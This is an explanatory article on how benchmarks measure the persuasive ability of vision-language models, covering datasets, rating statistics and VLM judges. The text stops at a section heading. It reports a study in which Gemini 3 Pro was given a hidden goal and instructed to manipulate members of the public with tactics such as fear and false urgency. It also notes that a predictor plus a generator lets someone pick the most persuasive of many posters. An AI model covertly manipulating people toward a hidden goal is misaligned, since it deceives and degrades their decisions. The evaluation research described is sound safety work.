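# Multimodal persuasion benchmarks: how the persuasive ability of vision-language models is measured, and whether the benchmarks should be published

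## What does a multimodal persuasion benchmark measure?

Persuasion is an attempt to influence what another person believes, feels, intends or does. Advertisers, health agencies and political campaigns persuade with pictures as much as with words, and AI systems can now write a slogan, design a poster or estimate which of two posters a given audience will respond to better. In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers, so that researchers can compare models. A multimodal persuasion benchmark tests persuasion through text, images and video. The models tested are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which accept text, images and sometimes video, and reply in text. When a test calls for a new picture, researchers can have the VLM write a description and pass it to a separate image generator.

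*PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected images and viewers' ratings for 596 messages, including "Do not smoke". For a poster with that message, the field calls whoever makes it the persuader, whoever looks at it the persuadee, and whoever decides whether it worked the judge. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computational persuasion, sorts the research by which of these roles the AI plays. A person or a model can fill any of them. Readers of a score need to know who filled each role, because in some tests models fill all three and no human sees the poster.

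### Five quantities under one name

Researchers use "persuasion score" for at least five different things. The table sets them out for the poster.

| Quantity | What the model does | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Names the technique in the poster, such as an appeal to guilt | Matching the label that human annotators chose |
| Prediction | Estimates how convincing viewers will find the poster | Coming close to the viewers' own ratings |
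| Production | Makes a poster, or writes the description for one | A strong response from the audience |
| Resistance | Plays the persuadee and faces a poster that pushes it to change its answer | Holding its position |
| Propensity | Receives a goal or a request and may or may not try to persuade | Trying often, whether or not it succeeds |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on the next. Suppose the poster shows a man coughing while his daughter watches. A VLM and the annotators both label it "appeal to guilt", so the model gets full marks for recognition. Asked how strongly the poster will motivate a 45-year-old smoker, the same model answers 8 out of 10, but the smoker gives it a 2. A recognition test can't detect that mistake. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) splits successful persuasion into an act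 by the persuader and its uptake by the persuadee, and deals only with the act. *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (2022) likewise labels the strategies in image advertisements but doesn't address whether the advertisements worked.

Predicting what will persuade people and producing it are different skills, so a model may rank other people's posters well and still write dull descriptions of its own. But someone with a good predictor and a mediocre generator can produce a hundred posters and keep the one with the highest predicted score. This is a large part of why publishing the data behind a predictor is contentious.

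Testing a VLM's resistance to persuasion requires a different poster, such as one with an invented medical chart that presents light cigarettes as harmless. A VLM that designs excellent anti-smoking posters could still accept the chart. A higher resistance score is not always better, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly but would also ignore a genuine chart.

A model's propensity to use manipulative tactics can be a poor guide to how many people it persuades. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it argue with members of the public over text chat. In one condition they instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In another they did not ask for such tactics and told it not to deceive. They then counted replies that contained at least one of eight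 manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they moved on those policies.

### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

When people ask how persuasive an AI system is, most of them mean production, which depends on what counts as an audience response. Researchers measure that response at three levels.

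Perceived persuasiveness is the viewer's own rating of the message. Kim and colleagues asked people how strongly an image motivated them to adopt the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. Attitude change is the shift in a person's stated position that the message causes. Researchers estimate it by randomly assigning people to see the message or something else, then comparing the groups. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and rated the stance again. The AI's effect exceeded that of randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 percentage points. Behaviour change is the message's effect on what people do. For the poster, this is the reduction in the number of cigarettes people smoke, which almost nobody running a benchmark can measure.

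The levels can diverge for several reasons. A lifelong non-smoker may rate the poster a 10 but have no smoking habit to change. A smoker may sincerely find it moving and still smoke on the way home, because a poster doesn't treat nicotine addiction. A rating also lacks a comparison group, so it cannot distinguish people the poster persuaded to quit from those who had already decided to.

Tobacco research gives mixed evidence on whether ratings of a message predict its effect on smokers. *Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* tested messages about e-cigarettes on three groups of smokers. In one group, people rated the message written for them as more effective than the general ones, but their intentions to quit were no different. In another, the tailored message got lower ratings and was also associated with lower intentions to quit. *Developing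 Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* cites meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) in which perceived effectiveness predicts both intentions to quit and actual quitting. Ratings of the poster are therefore a reasonable first filter for choosing among drafts, but much weaker evidence of how many people a model could get to stop smoking.

People can also change their attitudes without changing what they do. In the health part of their study, Akbulut and colleagues had participants choose between two invented food supplements. Among people who began on the side the model opposed, about 55% switched after talking to the version with manipulative instructions, compared with about 46% of those who read one-sided information cards instead. But only about 11% of all participants who talked to that version gave up part of their bonus payment for a trial of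 a supplement, compared with 10% in the card group, a difference well within chance. In the investment part, the model changed people's stated choices and also raised the share who staked bonus money on them from 52% to 62%. Researchers therefore have to check in each domain whether a change of mind leads to action.

The cards in that experiment were themselves persuasive, so the percentages measure what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material. The effect compared with no material could be larger. The poster's measured effect likewise depends on whether the comparison group sees a blank wall or the words "Do not smoke" in plain type.

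### Rational persuasion and manipulation

None of the measures so far distinguishes a good argument from a deceptive or exploitative one. The poster scores well if it makes people quit, whatever is on it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposes the definitions that several later tests rely on. It divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making or their autonomy in it. Because the definition concerns the method, a manipulative message on this view wrongs its target even if the result is good for them.

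*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the later experiments, instead defines harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. A faked photograph that frightens smokers into quitting is manipulation under the first definition but arguably not under the second, since quitting is good for them. Anyone who labels a dataset of posters has to pick one definition, and the labels will depend on that choice.

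A poster with a real photograph of a smoker's diseased lung is a harder case, because it frightens people and is meant to. The longer definitions don't treat fear alone as a sign of manipulation, although King's example of manipulation is an AI model that uses fear to push someone into a bad medical decision. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that relevant emotion has a proper place in rational thought, and they define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers. The labelling guide that Akbulut and colleagues used for "appeal to fear" has the same restriction. The danger in the photograph is real, so the poster counts as rational persuasion, and a smoker who had underestimated the risk may well make a better decision after seeing it.

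Frightening messages also tend to be informative. *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes* compared four messages among 2,249 people. The message about formaldehyde scored highest for informativeness and raised the most negative emotion. A classifier that flagged every frightening item as manipulative would also flag some of the most informative ones.

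A true picture can still mislead. If the lung were replaced with a real photograph of a lung cancer patient aged twenty-five, nothing in the photograph would be false, but it would invite viewers to treat a rare case as typical. El-Sayed and colleagues include presenting isolated incidents as trends among the techniques of fearmongering. To label this poster correctly, a judge, human or machine, needs to know how common the disease is at that age, which the image doesn't show. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since much real persuasion mixes the two. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session.

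### Correlation, agreement and spread

Correlation, one of three statistics that recur in the results of these benchmarks, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from −1 (one rises whenever the other falls) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1. If a model and a group of viewers both rate fifty anti-smoking posters, a high correlation means that the model tends to give higher ratings to the posters that the viewers rate higher. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their rank order. Neither requires the scores to match, so a model that rates every poster exactly three points too high still has a perfect correlation with the viewers. Low values are also weaker than they look, because the share of variation that a straight line accounts for is the square of Pearson's correlation. A correlation of 0.3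 accounts for only 9%.

Rater agreement concerns the people or models who supply the labels. Raw percentages flatter them, because raters who guess will sometimes coincide. Fleiss' kappa, which works for three or more raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose three annotators mark each poster as a fear appeal or not, and use the two labels equally often. Any two of them would agree by chance half the time. If pairs of annotators actually agree on 80% of posters, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports high kappas of 0.87 and 0.75, but its annotators were judging whether generated pictures and videos looked realistic and matched their instructions. Whether an image persuades depends more on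 the viewer, so a smoker and a non-smoker who disagree about whether a poster persuades them may both be reporting accurately.

Whether something is manipulative is also hard to agree on. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative cues, and on clear examples it matched expert labels about 95% of the time. On a set weighted towards borderline cases, its accuracy against lay raters fell to 57%. They also had specialists label a small sample of the borderline replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between the specialists and the model, and −0.046, slightly below chance, between the specialists and lay raters. The 30.3% and 8.8% above come from this automated judge. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, but the exact figures would probably change with another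 judge.

Standard deviation is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average. If four viewers rate one poster 4, 5, 5 and 6, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. If they rate another poster 0, 0, 10 and 10, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is 5. The first poster leaves everyone lukewarm. A campaign that could pick its viewers would want the second, because it works very well on half its audience.

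### Why pictures need their own tests

Most of the careful experiments on people use text alone. Akbulut and colleagues call this a limitation of their work, and King lists image, audio and video among the next things to study. Replacing each picture with a written description, so that the text methods could be reused, would lose much of what makes the picture persuasive. For example, "A man coughs while his daughter watches" reports the content of a poster but leaves out the look on the daughter's face. People also treat a photograph, unlike a sentence describing it, as evidence that something happened, and image generators can now make such images on request. Video adds voice, gaze and gesture, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the cues that lead people to respond to a machine as they would to a person.

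Some results support this. When Qiu and colleagues tried to persuade VLMs, captions recovered only part of the images' extra effect. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human audiences by Antonetti and others, in which guilt appeals that combined text with images kept people persuaded for longer than text alone.

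## How do datasets put a persuasiveness score on an image or a video?

A dataset can record which persuasive technique an image uses, how viewers rate the image, or what an audience does after seeing it. For filmed speakers, it can also record who won the argument. Technique labels don't show whether the image persuaded anyone. Ratings, votes and likes give some evidence of that, but ratings vary greatly between viewers, and votes and likes depend on many things besides the image.

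### Technique labels

For *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) collected 950 English memes from Facebook groups about politics, vaccines, COVID-19 and gender equality. Annotators marked which of 22 propaganda techniques each meme used, first from its text alone and then from the whole meme. They worked separately, then met to agree on the final labels. Comparing the two passes gives an idea of how much the picture contributes. Annotators found smears (attacks on someone's reputation) in 263 memes from the text alone and in 602 when they could also see the picture. Appeals to fear or prejudice rose from 57 to 91.

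The main source of advertising images is a collection from *Automatic Understanding of Image and Video Advertisements* (Hussain, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), annotated with topics, sentiments, symbols, and what each advertisement asks the viewer to do and why. *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* used images from this collection. Two research assistants labeled each image with up to three persuasion strategies, and a third broke ties. For a batch of 250 images, assistants also outlined the part of the picture that showed each strategy.

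Labels like these are useful for training a detector or counting how often a campaign uses fear. But to study which strategies work with which age groups and genders, *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* had to apply its model to a separate set of 1,600 campaigns by 30 Fortune 500 companies.

### Rating a tweet with and without its picture

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ImageArg*, tried to isolate what a picture adds to an argument. Their annotators read the text of a tweet about gun control and rated its persuasiveness from 0 to 4. They then saw the text with its image and rated it again. Each annotator's gain is

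gain = max(score with image − score for text alone, 0)

and the image's score is the average gain across three annotators. An image counts as persuasive if that average exceeds 0.5.

The subtraction improves on a single rating, because a strong text no longer raises the score of a weak image. Setting negative gains to zero is harder to defend. Suppose that the image raises one annotator's score by 2, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's by 2. The average change is zero, but the formula gives (2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.67, and the image counts as persuasive. Random variation in the ratings can therefore push an image's score up but never below zero. Annotators also know that only the image changed between the two ratings, which may prompt some of them to change their score.

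Liu and colleagues report annotator agreement for other labels but not for persuasiveness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for the tweet's stance and 0.51 for whether the image appealed to emotion. Some annotators saw sadness or anxiety in a picture that others had no emotional reaction to.

In *Overview of ImageArg-2023*, Liu, Elaraby and colleagues (2023) extended the corpus to 2,314 tweets on gun control and abortion and invited other teams to predict the labels. About 30% of the images counted as persuasive. The best entry reached an F1 score of 0.556 on image persuasiveness, compared with 0.865 on stance. F1 combines the share of a system's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In the test set, 106 of 300 images were persuasive, so a program that answered "yes" every time would score about 0.52, assuming the organisers calculated F1 for the "persuasive" class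 as they did for the stance task. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the systems were weak or the labels were too noisy for any system to predict well.

### From 596 messages to 28,454 images

PVP, the dataset by Kim and colleagues, is much larger than ImageArg and concerns behaviour instead of argument. The researchers started with 20 topics, 15 of them modelled on US government departments. For each topic, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 28 to 30 messages urging a person to do something, such as "Fasten your seatbelt" or "Do squats", for a total of 596.

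They then chose nine strategies. An image can appeal to how others will see the viewer, to the viewer's own emotions, to other people's emotions, or to some other consequence. Each of these four appeals has a positive version, which shows the benefit of acting, and a negative version, which shows the harm of not acting, making eight strategies. The ninth is the bandwagon appeal, the claim that everyone else is already doing it. GPT-4o supplied three premises, or specific reasons, for each strategy, so each message had 27 premises. One premise for "Do not smoke" is that other people will appreciate a smoke-free environment.

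For each premise, the researchers sought one picture from the image generator DALL-E 3 and one from Google Image Search, or 54 per message and 32,184 in total. They discarded Google images containing more than 20 characters of text, then used GPT-4o to check whether each picture conveyed its premise. When asked for a score directly, the model gave high marks even to images it had identified as irrelevant. Having it interpret the image first and then score the interpretation worked better. On a sample of 50 images, the average of three such scores correlated at about 0.50 (DALL-E) and 0.56 (Google) with the judgement of two of the researchers, so some unsuitable images probably remained.

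The check rejected 133,556 candidates from Google and only 1,931 from DALL-E. The researchers also removed violent, offensive or sexually embarrassing pictures by hand, leaving 28,454 images. This manual step may have excluded graphic pictures like those in anti-smoking campaigns. If it did, PVP is a poor guide to how well shocking images persuade.

A survey company recruited 2,521 Korean adults, spread evenly across genders and age groups from the twenties to the fifties. Each person rated the images for only one message. For the seatbelt message, participants had to assume that they usually do not fasten their seatbelt and rate from 0 to 10 how much each image made them want to fasten it. Participants then reported whether they actually had the habit and completed questionnaires on personality, values and moral views. Kim and colleagues report a completion time of 24 minutes, or about twelve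 seconds for each picture or question.

### What an average of four ratings hides

The average rating in PVP was 4.65. Images that showed the viewer's own negative emotions scored highest, at 5.83, and images that threatened the viewer's reputation scored lowest, at 3.73. DALL-E's images scored slightly higher than Google's.

These averages cover thousands of ratings, but Kim and colleagues planned for only four per image. If four people rated an anti-smoking image 1, 3, 6 and 9, the average would be 4.75, which is very close to typical for the dataset, even though none of the four ratings is within a point of it. The person who answered 9 might be a smoker with a new baby, and the person who answered 1 might dislike being lectured. If the 9 had been a 2, the average would have been 3.

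Statisticians estimate the standard deviation in the wider population by dividing the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of raters, then taking the square root. Here that gives 3.5. Dividing 3.5 by the square root of four gives a standard error of 1.75, which is roughly how much the average would vary from one group of four to another. For a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the population's average, extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the sample's average. It runs from −0.8 to 10.3, which is wider than the rating scale. With the same spread, it would take about 190 raters to estimate the average to within half a point.

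PVP's design makes its comparisons between strategies much more reliable than its comparisons between messages. Each rater saw images from all nine strategies, so a person who gives low marks lowers all nine averages together. With about 13,000 ratings per strategy, the gap between 5.83 and 3.73 is far too large to be sampling error. But each person rated only one message, which left about four raters per message. "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19 and "Do squats" averaged 1.70. Kim and colleagues suggest that people respond better to behaviour that is easy and plainly necessary. That is plausible, and it fits the averages for whole topics, which cover over a hundred people each, reasonably well. But the squats score could also be low because the few people who got that survey happened to hate squats.

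Raters of the same message hardly agreed on which of its images were more persuasive. Fleiss' kappa averaged −0.027 across messages, slightly worse than chance. Kappa is strict here because it treats scores of 7 and 8 as no closer than 0 and 10, but grouping the scores into low, middle and high did not raise it (−0.030). Agreement was highest, at 0.37, for the message "Do not visit dangerous countries".

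Kim and colleagues regard the disagreement as expected because people with different values respond to different pictures. They keep every rating alongside the rater's profile so that users of the data need not rely on averages. But careless clicking would produce the same kappa, so the researchers showed each rater three images twice and checked whether the scores differed by more than 2 points. They excluded only three people, each of whom had failed at least two of three reliability checks, which makes widespread random answering unlikely. The checks are weaker evidence that ordinary ratings were consistent, because the repeated images were chosen for being very good or very bad.

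### Habits and personality

People gave images an average rating of 5.0 if they already practised the behaviour being promoted, and 4.3 if they did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that people rate images in a way that affirms their existing habits. The gap may also arise because the two groups rated different mixes of messages. Most people who rated seatbelt images probably wear seatbelts, and safety messages get high ratings anyway, so pooling all messages could produce a gap even if habit had no effect.

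The paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between ratings of images showing negative consequences and both agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). These correlations can't describe individuals. Two traits that each correlate at 0.95 with the same ratings must correlate with each other at 0.80 or more, and the ten-item questionnaire treats these two as separate traits. If the correlations did describe individuals, an advertiser could use the questionnaire to predict almost exactly how someone's ratings of such images would compare with other people's. The best model that Kim and colleagues trained to predict individual ratings reached a correlation of only 0.25 on the main test, with or without much help from the profiles.

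According to the method section, the researchers sorted trait scores into four bins before calculating the correlation, but it is unclear whether they also averaged the ratings in each bin. Averaging would help explain why the correlation is as high as 0.95. If the average ratings in the four bins were 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, the correlation across the bins would be 1, even though knowing a person's bin would barely help predict that person's rating. The 0.95 is therefore not evidence that images can be matched to personalities with anything like that accuracy.

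### Can people report what motivates them?

Kim and colleagues defend self-reported ratings partly on the grounds that tracking behaviour for 596 messages would be expensive and intrusive. To learn whether an image had stopped people from posting their account number on social media, for example, researchers would have to monitor their posts for a long time. They also argue that earlier image datasets used the same kind of rating and that psychologists consider self-reports a reliable proxy for behaviour. They cite, among other work, Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. But a rating given seconds after seeing a picture comes before a settled intention, so that research supports PVP only indirectly.

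Critics can reply that people are bad at predicting their own motivation, and that PVP's question makes this especially hard. Someone who has worn a seatbelt for twenty years has to imagine being a person who doesn't, then guess how a picture would affect that person. If everyone overstated their motivation by two points, the ranking of images wouldn't change, but errors that differ by strategy would make it unreliable. For instance, people may be reluctant to admit that they care what the neighbours think, and images that threaten the viewer's reputation ranked last. We can't tell from PVP's ratings whether such images are weak or whether raters underreport their effect. Kim and colleagues plan to measure behaviour on a few topics, which could help to settle this.

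### Counting likes

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, use people's behavior on social media instead of self-reports. For their benchmark, PersuasionBench, they paired company tweets that came from the same account within 45 days of each other and had similar content but clearly different numbers of likes. Because the sender and period are the same, they treat each pair as a natural experiment on the content. They found 1.57 million pairs, including many in which one or both tweets had an image. In one pair about climate change, the wording is nearly the same but the pictures differ.

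The method captures real behaviour on a larger scale than any survey could. But a like is a weak sign of persuasion, since people like posts they already agree with, and someone can be persuaded to buy a printer without liking the tweet about it. Likes also depend on how many people saw the post, which the pairing doesn't account for. If 10,000 people see one tweet and 0.2% like it, it gets 20 likes. If 50,000 people see another and 0.1% like it, it gets 50 likes and counts as more persuasive, even though each viewer was half as likely to like it.

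Singh and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.006) between the number of days separating two tweets and the difference in their likes, so a steady drift over the 45 days is unlikely to explain that difference. A news event, a celebrity's repost or a better hour of the day could still explain it in a particular pair.

Some pairs also differ in subject. One from Southern Utah University compares a tweet about things to do after final exams with one about hot springs near Cedar City, and hot springs may be more appealing. For the 68,000 pairs meant for the task of improving only the image, the selection rules require similar pictures but set no minimum similarity for the text, so the difference in likes may have nothing to do with the picture. The language models that Singh and colleagues tested were also given captions and keywords written by another model instead of the pictures. PersuasionBench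 is therefore better evidence about what gets a company's tweet liked than about visual persuasion.

Singh and colleagues nevertheless have some evidence that human judgement is a poor guide to persuasiveness. They compared the budget a company's marketers gave each of more than 1,000 advertisements with how the advertisement performed, and found correlations between 0.04 and 0.21. They call these correlations statistically insignificant, but the p-values in their table are tiny, so the relationship is weak but probably not zero. Budgets are also only a rough measure of how well marketers expected an advertisement to perform, since companies may spend heavily on a product because it is hard to sell.

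### Filmed people

In most video datasets, the persuader is a person on camera. Kim and colleagues list a 2014 dataset by Park and others of filmed reviews, mostly of movies, rated for how persuasive the speaker seemed. Such ratings can help a model learn which words, expressions and gestures seem convincing. But they have the usual weakness of self-reports, and a person talking to a camera is very different from an edited advertisement.

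Debates provide a measure closer to attitude change. The live audience of *Intelligence Squared*, a US debate series, votes for, against or undecided before and after each debate. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) explains that the winner is the side whose share of the vote grows more. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5, presumably both from undecided voters.

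*M2P2* (2020) used 58 of these debates to make 852 one-minute clips of single speakers, and labelled each clip by whether the speaker's team won, so an unpersuasive clip from a winning team gets the same label as the team's best argument. The labels also come from only 58 independent results, and the study had no control group to show how opinion would have changed without the debate.

Players have more at stake in social deduction games, where some have secret roles and must mislead the rest. *Werewolf Among Us* (2022) used existing videos, many from YouTube, of groups of four to six players, and labelled the persuasion strategies in their talk and the outcome of each game. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, added labels for truthfulness to 2,360 utterances from such games. The rules and the players' secret moves reveal what each speaker knew, so the researchers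 could label a claim as a lie without guessing from the speaker's face. In games by experienced players on YouTube, 36.8% of statements offered as evidence were false, compared with 11.5% among novices. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a model recognises a strategy or a lie, but the labels don't measure how much each remark persuaded the other players.

Rated videos are still scarcer than rated images. PVP alone has 28,454 rated images, over 33 times the number of debate clips in *M2P2*. There is also less video to rate. The advertising collection by Hussain and colleagues, for example, contains 64,832 images and 3,477 videos. Video also takes longer to judge. A PVP rater could rate 54 images and complete three questionnaires in 24 minutes, while just watching 54 half-minute advertisements would take 27 minutes.

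## Can vision-language models judge whether an image persuades?

People's ratings apply only to the images they saw, so a poster from a new model has no rating. Kim and colleagues paid their raters $2.90 each, or about $7,300 for some 1,000 hours' work, and comparing five image generators this way would require new ratings for each. Benchmark builders therefore want an automated evaluator, a model that predicts how persuasive people would find an image. It is cheap to run and applies the same scoring standard in every experiment. Tests so far, on models from 2024 and 2025, suggest that it is a weak substitute for human raters.

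### Predicting one person's rating

Kim and colleagues designed an evaluator for PVP that takes a message, an image and a written profile of the viewer's values or personality, and returns a score from 0 to 10. They held back one viewer's rating of each image, 28,454 ratings in all, and tested how well several models predicted them. Some models received the image, and others received GPT-4o's description of it. The error in the table is the root mean square error, a typical distance between prediction and rating that gives extra weight to large misses.

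| Model | Input | Spearman correlation | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Image | 0.19 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | Description | 0.16 | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Image | 0.13 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Description | 0.15 | 3.84 |
| LLaMA3-8B, no extra training | Description | 0.07 | 3.71 |
| LLaMA3-8B, trained on PVP | Description | 0.25 | 3.40 |

The best evaluator is a small text model that scores GPT-4o's description of an image rather than the image itself, so anything the description leaves out can't affect the score. Its error is also large. Answering 5 every time would have given an error of about 3.2 if viewers had used all eleven scores equally often. This comparison is rough because the real ratings follow a bell curve with extra peaks at 0 and 10, but the evaluator's scores are clearly more useful for ranking images than for predicting the rating a person will give.

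Adding a profile of the viewer's values made little difference. The correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.25, while NDCG, which measures how well a model ranks the highest-rated images first, fell from 0.43 to 0.42.

### How much of a rating is predictable?

The trained evaluator's correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining 94% comes from disagreement between viewers of the same image. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.151 for the ratings of PVP's AI-generated images. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, here VLMs.) For numerical ratings, alpha is usually close to the correlation between two randomly chosen viewers of the same image, so one viewer's rating would predict another's less accurately than the trained evaluator does.

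The same figure gives a rough upper limit for a judge that knows nothing about the viewer. If each rating is the image's average among all possible viewers plus a personal deviation, and the averages account for 15% of the variation, then a judge that knew every average exactly would have a correlation of √0.15, or 0.39, with individual ratings. On this estimate, the evaluator captures about two-fifths of what such a judge could.

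The other 85% is personal, and no model could predict some of it, such as the effect of a viewer's mood or a careless click. But much of it seems to come from how people use the scale. Lee and colleagues found that individual raters' average ratings ranged from 0.02 to 10, with 22% of raters averaging below 3 and 12% above 7. A model that had seen a few of someone's earlier ratings could correct for this, but a questionnaire about values apparently contains little information about how a person uses the scale.

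The correlation of 0.25 may also overstate how well the evaluator judges pictures. Viewers like some messages far more than others, so a model can get a positive correlation by scoring safety messages high and messages about squats low, even if it can't tell a good seatbelt picture from a bad one. Kim and colleagues retrained the evaluator and tested it on messages it had not seen, and the correlation was 0.30. That rules out memorising particular messages, but the evaluator could still score "Go indoors during lightning storms" high because it is recognisably a safety message. A campaign choosing among fifty pictures for one message needs to know the correlation among pictures for that message.

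When Kim and colleagues tested only on images rated 0–2 or 8–10, the correlation rose to 0.32, which still accounts for only about 10% of the variation. They reason that telling good images from bad ones matters more in practice than sorting the middling ones. But removing the middle of a scale raises the correlation even if the judge is no better, because the remaining ratings are further apart.

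### Too many images count as persuasive

Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, gave VLMs an easier task. They kept only the PVP images that all four raters scored as weak (0–2) or all four scored as strong (8–10). This left 562 images, 384 weak and 178 strong. The VLMs had to answer yes or no to whether each image was persuasive for its message.

OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 176 of the 178 strong images as persuasive, but also 169 of the 384 weak ones. Its accuracy was 70%, while labelling every image unpersuasive would have scored 68%. GPT-5-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL scored between 55% and 64%, and most of their errors were also weak images labelled persuasive. The bias persisted when Park and Kim added images with less agreement, and it also appeared in other models, including one trained to reason at length before answering.

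Some of the labels are probably wrong, because four people can agree by chance. If 30% of all ratings fell between 0 and 2 and viewers answered independently, about 230 of PVP's 28,454 images would get four weak ratings by chance. Park and Kim had 141 new people judge the 562 images, and their answers matched the labels 78% of the time. GPT-5's 70% therefore looks less bad than it would if the labels were perfect. But label noise should produce mistakes in both directions, whereas GPT-5 made 169 in one direction and 2 in the other.

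To find out where the mistakes came from, Park and Kim measured what they call visual persuasive factors, at three levels:

- Perceptual factors are colour and brightness, including whether they suit the message.
- Compositional factors concern whether the eye-catching or relevant parts of the picture lie near its centre or near the points that divide it into thirds.
- Semantic factors are the presence of a person, of text, or of the key object in the message, such as the knife in "Be careful when using a knife".

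The key object mattered most at the semantic level. The odds that people had rated an image as strong were 3.4 times as high if it showed the object. VLMs also favored images with the object, but too strongly. Even among images that people had rated as weak, the odds that GPT-5 answered yes were 2.2 times as high when the object was present. A picture of a knife is relevant to a message about knives, but it may not give anyone a reason to be careful. The models were also more likely to answer yes if the image contained a person, which made no clear difference to the human ratings.

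Park and Kim then tried to steer the models by adding instructions to the prompt. Telling the models to treat people in the picture as neutral unless they clearly helped the message cut the share of weak images called persuasive by 9.4 percentage points, averaged over the four models. An instruction covering all nine factors at once cut it by only 1.0 point. Telling the models which key objects were in the picture, without any caution about how to use them, lowered the F1 score of all four. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised F1 by 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL but lowered it by 6.0 for Gemma 3.

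### Do explanations make the verdict better?

To account for raters' different scales, Lee and colleagues counted a rating as a vote for the image if it fell in the top quarter of that rater's own scores and as a vote against if it fell in the bottom quarter. They ignored the rest. In one example, scores of 8, 7, 8 and 5 became three votes for and one against. The vote against was the 7, which must have come from someone who usually scored higher, while the 5 counted in favour. They kept an image if at least 75% of its votes agreed. Each person rated only one message, so the votes make the comparison a campaign needs, between pictures for the same message.

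They used only the AI-generated images, which the filter reduced from 14,161 to about 1,029. They used 823 of these for training and 206, with different messages, for testing. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on persuasive images and the accuracy on unpersuasive ones, so guessing gives 50%. Four small VLMs scored between 51% and 65% before training on the correct labels and between 72% and 75% afterwards. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn to judge the pictures themselves, although it covers only pictures on which viewers mostly agreed.

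Three of the four untrained models judged worse when they first wrote down their reasons, and Phi-3.5-Vision's score fell from 65% to 57%. The explanations contained the same error that Park and Kim describe. One model called a picture persuasive for the message "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine, but viewers had voted against the picture.

Lee and colleagues then trained the small models on explanations written by larger models, which were given the correct label and asked to justify it. Some prompts asked for a justification based on the whole scene and others for one based on particular details. Some also asked for evidence on the other side. Models trained on these explanations scored between 73% and 76%, about the same as those trained on labels alone, so writing explanations no longer made the verdicts worse.

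An explanation might still be useful to someone checking the judge, provided it reflects what the verdict depends on. To test this, Lee and colleagues checked whether the explanation described things that were in the image and whether the verdict followed from it. They also used an image editor to weaken the evidence the explanation cited, then measured whether the model became less confident in its verdict.

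Training on explanations raised the share of explanations that matched the image from 62% to 79% on average, and verdicts followed from the explanations about 9 percentage points more often. On the editing test, however, the untrained models did best. The trained models' verdicts were less likely to change when the evidence they cited was edited. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training explanations listed minor details alongside important ones. Someone who reads a trained judge's explanation may wrongly believe they know why it chose a poster.

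These tests also relied on automated judges. GPT-5 agreed poorly with people on whether explanations matched the image (a kappa of 0.145), so the researchers rewrote the guidelines and switched to GPT-6 Astra, which reached 0.418. People also judged only 75% of the edits successful. The differences between training methods are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### What filtering for agreement leaves out

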